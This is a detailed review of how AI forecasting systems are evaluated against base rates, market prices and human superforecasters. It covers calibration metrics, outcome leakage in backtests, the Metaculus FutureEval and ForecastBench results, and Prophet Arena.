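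Resolved Market Forecasting, the test by Li and colleagues, is ten times larger and also does not let models search. On the newer half of its 3,000 Polymarket questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. The larger of two older Qwen models did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller did worse. Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones, and on the same questions Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1. Topic made a bigger difference than version, with Opus 4.1 scoring 0.102 on geopolitics (only 34 questions) and 0.205 on sports.

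Claude Opus had a miscalibration term of 0.012 on the newer questions, and its square root gives a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and frequency. Squaring the gaps removes their direction, so the term does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. On questions from before 2025, miscalibration was higher (0.023), but so was discrimination (0.048, compared with 0.034 on the newer questions). Better discrimination on the older questions is consistent with the model partly remembering some outcomes.

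Li and colleagues count every question resolved from 30 June 2025 as new to all four Claude models, but three of the models had training data that ran later than that. For Sonnet 4.6, whose data ran to January 2026, this affects about 480 of 1,152 questions. Remembering answers probably did not help much, because Opus 4.1, the only Claude model for which all the questions were new, had the best score.

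### Adding news and search

A model without search lacks information that any human forecaster would look up. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from January to July 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts from before each question was created. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose with the news from 47% to 59% in finance and from 52% to 59% in sports. It fell from 63% to 49% in entertainment and from 68% to 58% in technology. Each category has only 25 questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

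The models' explanations show how news can mislead them. One model correctly rated American tariffs on China as unlikely to pass 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. The model also correctly answered from memory that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. It switched to "no" after the news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

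The study's calibration figures have the same fault as KalshiBench's. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each of its chosen answers a probability of at least 50%, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so its average could not have exceeded 0.34. Some of its confidence figures must therefore have been misread during scoring. GPT-5's figures look consistent. Its average Brier score across the six categories improved from 0.23 to 0.21 when it was given news, while its average ECE barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.20.

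In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten models to forecast 150 Kalshi questions at five points between each market's opening and close, both without search and with the models running their own searches. Search improved every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market's Brier score without search, but with search its score was 48% worse than the market's.

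The gains from search were largest just before the close, partly because Lee and colleagues divide each model's score by the market's, which is very small by then. A single article with the wrong date would also do the most to spoil the test at that point. Lee and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration, and they give no margins of error.

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, found that a model's rank depends on whether it does its own research. Its second benchmark has 1,417 difficult questions. When agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 led with a Brier score of 0.131, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143 and GPT-5.4 at 0.151. When every model received the same evidence, Gemini beat Claude. In the third edition, run between June and August 2026, FutureSearch reports a score of 0.116 for Claude Opus 5 on 2,015 yes-or-no questions. The Claude models scored much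 worse without search on Polymarket questions, at 0.183 to 0.192, but the difference doesn't show how much search helps because the questions weren't the same.

### Overconfident or underconfident?

Some research agents seem too cautious. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that was asked in October 2025 whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections usually drew 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and gave a probability of 25%. Voters cast more than two million ballots.

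The same agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, after describing exactly how the resolution later passed. It also gave a 10% chance of confirmed direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, and Donald Trump called Nicolás Maduro the next month.

These cases come from an audit of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so they do not show how it errs on average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have similar misses among its worst forecasts. The audit also includes an error in the other direction. The agent gave an 85% probability that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, but the peso fell by about 5%.

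Calling the agent underconfident is also confusing. FutureSearch uses the word to mean that an agent is reluctant to follow its own evidence to an unusual conclusion. But a probability of 8% is far from 50%, so if events given that probability happen more than 8% of the time, the agent is overconfident that they will not happen. On a reliability diagram for "yes", the reluctance would raise the points at the low end above the diagonal, just as overconfidence does.

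The choice of questions can change whether a model appears to forecast too high or too low. A model that gave every question a 33% chance of "yes" would be too low on average in KalshiBench, where 40% of the questions resolved "yes", and too high in the test by Lee and colleagues, where 27% did.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that the 2025 models were overconfident without search, at least for forecasts above 90%, but only a handful of examples suggest that agents with search are too cautious. Two studies, one by Karkar and Chopra and the other by Lee and colleagues, tested the same models on the same questions with and without outside information, but neither reports whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident on average in each condition.

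### How outcomes leak into a backtest

The question itself can reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that realises it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet.

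Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In another dataset the share was at least 10%. Questions written after the events from news reports have a further bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

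Training data is a second source of leakage. Developers publish a cutoff date to warn users that a model's knowledge may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 normally responded that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They caution that the answer may have been a guess, since the press had discussed the visit in October.

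They suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question. KalshiBench leaves no such gap. Nel gives October 2025 as the cutoff for two of the models and accepts questions that closed on or after 1 October.

Answers can also leak through web search. Search engines can limit results to pages published before a certain date, but website owners update old pages, and the recorded dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched pages dated before October 2024 for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize, although the committee did not announce it until October.

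Search rankings can also leak information, even when every page has the right date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some benchmarks therefore replace the live web with a fixed archive. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closed environment in which researchers can repeat a test under the same conditions. *FutureSim* (2026) turns off web search and uses 7.36 million news articles, with new ones released each day over a simulated 88 days.

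An archive does not remove what a model learned in training. The questions in FutureSearch's second benchmark are set in October 2025, but Claude Opus 4.7's training data ran to January 2026, and its forecasts appeared to use knowledge from after that October.

### Telling a model to forget

Researchers who lack recent questions have tried telling models to ignore what they learned after a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

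Without the instruction, the models' average Brier score was about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap. The new questions were only slightly harder, since Metaculus users' early forecasts scored 0.232 on the old set and 0.243 on the new one. The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed a third of the gap, compared with 91% on business questions, which usually get less news coverage.

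Sometimes the leak is obvious from the written reasoning. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited the votes of the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. But with the instruction in place, 98.8% of the explanations by reasoning models did not mention later events, even though these models had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the others (0.067).

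This is a problem for methods that look for leakage in a model's explanation. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the explanation into separate claims, checks when each became knowable, and bases the forecast only on claims that were knowable by the forecast date. That removes explicit leaks such as the NATO answer. But a model that has memorized the outcome could still produce a probability that reflects it and support that probability with older facts.

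Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. They attribute the difference to outcomes leaked into the training data. Some of it may instead come from DeepSeek's data containing more background information about that autumn, which would help even if the data included none of the outcomes.

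### How much leakage improves a score

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome should have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, because a model's general knowledge becomes steadily more outdated.

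Li and colleagues found no sharp drop in performance at the cutoff, but similar scores before and after the cutoff do not by themselves rule out leakage in a backtest.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. Let b be the Brier score of the forecast the model would have made honestly, and suppose memory moves that forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so its square is (1 − w)²b, and the score improves by

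b − (1 − w)²b = b·w(2 − w)

When w is one half, the model gets 75% of the improvement in score that full knowledge of the outcome would give. For example, if leakage raises an honest forecast from 40% to 70% and the event happens, the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Under the formula, leakage matters most on surprising outcomes, where b is large.

Zhang and Stadie measured how much leaked answers improve a model's forecasts. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included invented news articles about 988 resolved questions. The text was the same for both copies except that the articles stated the outcomes for only one of them. A single article with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

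To test commercial models for leaks, they looked for a sudden change at the cutoff, because memory of outcomes should stop there while general knowledge should fade gradually. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived live forecasts by other OpenAI models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. This suggests leakage, but the estimate includes only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A second comparison, of four models including GPT-5.5 with models from other developers, found no significant drop at any model's own cutoff.

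The smallest effect that second comparison could reliably detect was about 0.05 to 0.11. The Claude models beat the base rate on Polymarket questions by 0.024 to 0.033, so undetected leakage could easily produce a lead of that size.

### Early claims of human parity

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made the best-known claim of this kind, which is now mainly of historical interest. It described its bot "539", built on GPT-4o with web search, as a superhuman forecaster. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the bot had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd.

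Over 177 questions, that difference adds up to 0.32. A single 60% forecast for an event that does not happen adds 0.36 to the total score, so one question could have reversed the result. The bot's original forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. It moved ahead only after its developers recalibrated its probabilities, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's. Halawi tested the bot on other questions and found that its advantage disappeared. Critics also suspected that answers had leaked to the bot, both because GPT-4o's cutoff was uncertain and because some Google results were wrongly dated.

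Even if a model matches the crowd's accuracy in a fair test, that might not show independent skill. Forecasting sites publish the crowd's probabilities, and a model can copy them if it finds them. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) instead blocks prediction-market sites from its agents' searches.

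Developers of later systems have measured leakage more carefully. The claim that *AIA Forecaster* matches superforecasters also rests on a backtest, and its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Even at that rate, if a model reads 20 results per question and leaks are spread at random, about 28% of its forecasts will involve at least one leak.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that leakage or the other flaws inflated the published results. They also describe a problem that would remain in a backtest without leakage. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A model forecasting from September 2024 could treat one candidate's victory as certain. About half the time it would have picked the winner, and it would then beat a calibrated model on nearly all of these questions.

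When researchers compare many models over a single period, the winner may be an overconfident model that happened to guess right. Adding more questions from the same months does not solve this, because their outcomes depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that one election does not determine every result.

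## Live tournaments against skilled human forecasters

In a live tournament, forecasters answer before the events happen, so the outcomes cannot appear in training data or search results. Two large projects use this approach to compare AI systems with people who have strong forecasting records. The website Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which AI forecasting bots compete with its Pro Forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters.

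Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme of the early 2010s. The company Good Judgment now sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. Metaculus chooses its Pro Forecasters, or Pros, for their record on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

### How FutureEval compares bots with Pros

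According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the project has three parts: a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt, regular tournaments for outside developers' bots, and human baselines. The comparison with Pros takes place in the main tournament, which has a $50,000 prize pool each season.

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the rules for spring 2026, when 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. Ten Pros answered a random sample of 99 of these questions. They had three days for each and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. They answered in the last 90 minutes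 of the Pros' three days, so neither side had much fresher news.

Metaculus then groups the forecasters into two teams. One consists of all ten Pros, and the other of the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions the Pros did not answer. Picking the best ten of 173 bots on the shared questions would have partly selected for luck on those questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

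The head-to-head score for a question that resolves yes is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

For a question that resolves no, the formula uses the two probabilities of no. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros say 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70) = −15.4. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.30) = +28.8. When the true probability is 70%, the bots' average score is −2.2, so the Pros' better forecast wins in the long run, although it loses by 28.8 points 30% of the time.

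This is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. It is also 100 times the log growth in wealth of a Kelly bettor who accepts the bots' probability and can trade at the Pros' probability without transaction costs.

### The gap since 2024

The table gives the bot team's average score in each season that had a Pro team. For scale, the last column shows a forecast that would lose the same amount on average if the Pros forecast 70% and the true probability was 70%.

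| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Equivalent forecast when 70% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 46% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 49% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 39% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 62% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 67% |

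The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The result's p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear 93.5% of the time. The interval in the table follows from that p-value and the score.

Over the first four seasons the bots made no visible progress against the Pros, and the intervals are wide enough that their true level might have been about −15 throughout. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026 they improved by almost 19 points, far more than chance would explain. The change of one point by the summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

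Neither 2026 result shows that the teams are equal. The spring interval includes a deficit of nearly 5 points, roughly what a forecaster loses by saying 55% when the Pros correctly say 70%. The summer interval is wider, so the smaller summer gap is weaker evidence that the teams are equal than the spring result.

The spring results also varied by type of question. The bots trailed the Pros by 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions, twice the overall deficit, and by 5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but beat them by 3.47 on questions that asked for a number. These samples are small, though a year earlier the bots had trailed by at least 14 points on every type.

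Better models and better scaffolds both seem to have contributed to the improvement. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give each model the same short prompt and a news summary. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these came 2nd out of 96 bots. In spring 2026, the best came 18th out of 173, and for the first time none reached the top ten. In a survey of developers, the ten highest-placed respondents all said they used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts.

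*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research up to May, estimates that newer models add about 0.9 points a month. It also found that the five best scaffolded bots in autumn 2025 beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points. Nine months of model progress plus a scaffolding gain of that size would total 13 to 19 points, close to the improvement in the Pro comparison. This estimate is rough because some bots already had good scaffolds in early 2025.

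The result applies to the strongest bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and performance declined as weaker bots joined.

### Individual rankings

Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. Wilson ranked all participants together on the shared questions by total peer score, which compares each one with all the others. In spring 2026, Pros took the first nine places, and the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came tenth and eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In the summer, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten.

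Discussion among the Pros may explain why they led the bots individually while the two teams were nearly level. Each Pro could see what the other nine thought, so their individual forecasts already had some of the benefit of pooling. The bots worked alone, so they had more to gain from taking a median.

Wilson warns against reading much into the exact order, because the more participants a table has, the more likely luck has put some in the wrong place. Ranking by total score also favours participants who answer every question. Preseen-Chestnut's average score in spring would have placed it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came fifteenth.

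The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, has produced more striking results for AI, but on less evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, reported that an AI agent from Preseen had come third in the spring Cup, behind two people, and described people and AI as statistically tied. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes these as closer to exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

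The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, and the August standings were interim. The next Cup opened on 28 August 2026, and Metaculus (2026) lists its closing date as 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

The many casual entrants also make a high Cup rank look better than it is. In spring 2026, Metaculus's own Claude 4.5 Sonnet bot placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But among the 54 participants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place is in the lower half.

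### How ForecastBench compares different sets of questions

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions, all of them yes-or-no. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated statistics such as share prices, economic indicators and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The two halves have equal weight in the overall score.

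AI developers can enter new systems at any time, but the superforecasters answered only once. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous author, reports that 39 of them submitted forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 521 of their dataset questions and 57 of their market questions had resolved. The two types are weighted equally, so the 57 market questions count for as much as the 521 dataset questions.

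Today's systems answer newer questions than the superforecasters did, so ForecastBench adjusts for differences in difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. A system from Cassi AI has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own, later questions.

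The benchmark then adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, 0.0769 in August, and converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

For the superforecasters this is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6, and Cassi's system has 76.6.

The published index is useful only for comparing forecasters on the same date. It is misleading as a record of progress because harder questions lower everyone's index. In April, the superforecasters had 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system had 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' index had dropped by 4.7 points. Dominus shows that their forecasts had not changed, but the average question had become harder.

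Cassi's lead on market questions is also far smaller than its margin of error. Dominus gives 95% intervals of −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. If the two errors are independent, the scores would have to differ by about 0.024 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and they differ by 0.005. A real gap as large as the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market could go unnoticed in a sample of this size. (Both groups also saw a recent market price for each question, so a good score may owe something to copying it.)

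### The July 2026 finding of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. Cassi's system, the strongest, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, runs several models and has another model evaluate their reasoning before it gives a final forecast.

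The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if accuracy were equal, the superforecasters would still lead by at least this much 14% of the time. That is too often to rule out equal accuracy, but it does not establish it. The evidence of parity is much better for Cassi than for the other three.

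AI systems reached the superforecasters' level at different times on the two kinds of question. They did so on dataset questions in May. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters by July on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions and gives results about ten days after an entry. The institute calls this a significant development but notes that language models may have an advantage on these questions, which involve looking up large amounts of data and working out base rates.

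It considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first publicly named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Dominus dates this to 29 June, 50 days after the date in the entry's name. New systems must wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard, so Cassi's seems to have ranked above that median from its first day there.

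The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable as time passes. The ranking could also change as more questions resolve. Many of the intervals overlap, so the institute considers parity a better description than an AI lead.

Parity came slightly earlier than the institute had projected. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the institute's straight-line extrapolation in October 2025 predicted parity in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus had used its own leaderboard to project that models with a single fixed prompt would overtake Pros around June 2027. That projection leaves out scaffolds, which the best tournament bots use.

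### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied about a week later that the comparison was unfair to human forecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its objections against how the benchmark works.

Good Judgment's main criticism of ForecastBench is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024. This is correct, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledges it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, adds that AI developers now know how the dataset questions are built and where the answers come from, so they can prepare for the questions in a way that the superforecasters could not.

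The differences in questions seem to matter less, at least for market questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' mix of questions happened to make the market easier or harder to beat. Correcting for this changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, under severe time pressure and with little chance to update. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams beat individuals. An average of about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question, whereas even a basic client commission involves at least 16, who can discuss the question and revise their forecasts. The benchmark therefore probably understates what a well-organised group of superforecasters can do, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

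FutureEval avoids much of this criticism. Its Pros can talk to each other, and they answer the same questions as the bots at the same time. In July, Good Judgment defended itself by noting that Metaculus had reported a large lead for the Pros in every FutureEval season. That was true of the results published by then, but the latest of those seasons had ended a year earlier. Metaculus released the spring 2026 result on 2 September, and the Pros did not have a large lead in either 2026 season.

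The two projects therefore support a similar conclusion despite their different weaknesses. FutureEval's human comparison is fair and current, but it covers only about a hundred shared questions a season. ForecastBench has many more questions, but its human baseline is old.

The objections about subject matter and time horizon apply to both ForecastBench and FutureEval. Good Judgment argues that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data is scarce. It says that even some ForecastBench market questions are easy to answer from records, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most that have resolved were short-term. Of the 90 market questions in the superforecasters' set, only 57 had resolved after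 two years. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved within about five months. Neither project therefore shows how well AI systems would forecast several years ahead, and neither tests how well people or bots revise a forecast as news arrives.

Good Judgment offers little evidence that people are still ahead on the questions it cares about. It says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small. It also points to September 2025, when superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, while the forecast from an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* was at times below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast cannot show that 100% confidence was justified.

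The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values instead of a yes or no. No results from the new round seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off exercise to postpone the problem without solving it, and would prefer a continuous contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

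A new human baseline would also differ from the old one because, as de Neufville notes, top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. The comparison would partly be between AI systems working alone and people working with AI.

### What the tournaments show about calibration

FutureEval and ForecastBench both use proper scoring rules, which reward calibration and discrimination together, so forecasters with equal scores can differ in calibration. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to events that happen 70% of the time and 30% to events that happen 30% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster separates events slightly better, into groups that happen 75% and 25% of the time, but gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points and also scores 0.21.

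So parity with superforecasters does not show whether AI probabilities are safe to take at face value. Wilson's spring analysis reports accuracy but gives no calibration figures for the bots or the Pros, and the Forecasting Research Institute's July post gives none for AI systems or superforecasters. Nobody appears to have published a reliability diagram that compares the 2026 bots with Pros or superforecasters on the same questions.

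Such a diagram would need several seasons of data. The spring comparison included 63 yes-or-no questions, which is about six forecasts per bin if they are spread evenly over ten bins. That is too few to detect even the example's 15-point overconfidence in a single bin. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions are also too few. Their 521 dataset questions would be enough for a rough diagram, but many come from the same data series and so may not be independent.

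There is slightly more calibration evidence for AI systems alone. FutureSearch publishes a ten-bin reliability diagram for the agents on its own benchmark and interprets points above the diagonal as underconfidence and points below it as overconfidence. If the diagram plots the probability of yes, that interpretation is correct only above 50%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, recalibrating the FutureEval bots of early 2025 improved their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. This corresponds to a typical error of about 13 percentage points in the stated probabilities, but those bots were far less accurate than the ones that nearly matched the Pros a year later.

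In spring 2026, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This would happen if the Pros usually leaned the same way as the bots but with more confidence. For example, if the Pros forecast 95% and the bots 90%, the bots score 5.4 points lower than the Pros when the event happens and 69.3 points higher when it does not. The pattern fits bots that were underconfident, but it also fits Pros who were slightly overconfident, and the published averages are not enough to distinguish the two.

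## Comparisons with market prices: do models know anything the market does not?

Researchers can compare models with market prices far more often than with hired expert forecasters, because prices are free to look up and exist for thousands of questions. But a model that can see the price can score well by repeating it.

### Why a copied price looks like skill

A model that reports a market's prices as its forecasts has the same calibration, discrimination and Brier score as the market, even though it adds no information about the events. Adding random errors of five percentage points to those prices worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025.

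*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examines the leaderboard from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, which included 130 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4o had the best Brier score on market questions, 0.100, with a prompt that included the market price. Fourteen of the top 15 entries had the price in their prompts. The price alone scored 0.069, better than all 130 entries. Subtracting the market's score from each entry's score shows this gap but doesn't change the ranking, because every score falls by the same amount.

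### A test for information beyond the price

A better test is a regression that predicts outcomes from the price and the model's forecast together. It uses log-odds, L(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which are 0 for a probability of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. With q as the price and p as the model's forecast, the regression is

L(probability of the event) = a + b·L(q) + c·L(p)

If the prices are right and the model adds nothing, then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. If c is above zero by more than chance would explain, then among contracts with the same price, events the model rates higher happen more often, so the model has some information that the price lacks. With a = 0, b = 0.7 and c = 0.3, a price of 60% and a forecast of 80% combine to give a probability of 67%.

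A model can pass this test with a worse Brier score than the market, because it only needs to add information that the price lacks. A model that copies the price exactly cannot pass, because the regression cannot estimate b and c separately. If a model stays very close to the price, the estimate of c is highly uncertain.

The price and the forecast must also date from the same moment. If the forecast is a week newer, c may be positive only because of that week's news. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) deals with the reverse problem. It tests models that cannot search for news, so it compares each model with the last price before the model's training cutoff. If nobody had traded by then, it uses the market's opening probability, which is 50% by default and easy to beat.

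Leakage is a particular danger here because a backtest that leaks outcomes gives the model information that the price did not contain, so the model would pass the test easily.

### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that is built on Kalshi's markets and adds 20 events a day. A search agent collects news about each event, and every model receives the same articles along with the latest prices and trading volumes. The models forecast each event several times, making each new forecast at the midpoint in time between the previous one and the market's close.

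The published results cover 23 models and 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. To measure returns, Yang and colleagues simulate a $1 bet on every contract, on whichever side is cheaper relative to the model's forecast. The table shows the five models they highlight.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Money back per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
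| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

All five models have a lower calibration error than the market, but only GPT-5 has a better Brier score. Its lead is 0.003, which is smaller than the 0.006 margin of error on each of the two scores. Every model lost money. In the table Yang and colleagues report, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had better returns than the market baseline, although they write that the leading models consistently did.

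The models could have achieved lower calibration errors without any new information about the events, because they had access to the price and tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market. If Kalshi's prices were somewhat too extreme, moving them towards 50% would by itself improve calibration. The regression on price and forecast could distinguish this effect from new information.

A smaller experiment on 100 events suggests that most of the useful information came from the price. Models did best with both news and prices, nearly as well with prices alone, and worst with neither. The news mainly made their results less variable.

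Yang and colleagues also looked for the stages at which forecasts go wrong. One is recalling past events, which a forecaster needs to do to work out base rates. They tested models on 100 Kalshi events that predated each model's training cutoff. The models remembered entertainment best and often misremembered weather and politics. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong about nearly all the weather and political events they claimed to recall. Even correct memories could be imprecise. When asked which song topped the American chart on 13 July 2023, Gemini named the right song but took it from the chart dated 15 July.

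Models also differ in how they use the articles they read. Yang and colleagues had a language model grade the models' written reasoning on a five-point scale, and checked a sample of its grades against human ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored much higher for combining it into an argument (4.14 against 3.19). Extra sources helped more on political questions than on sport or entertainment questions, and sometimes made a forecast worse.

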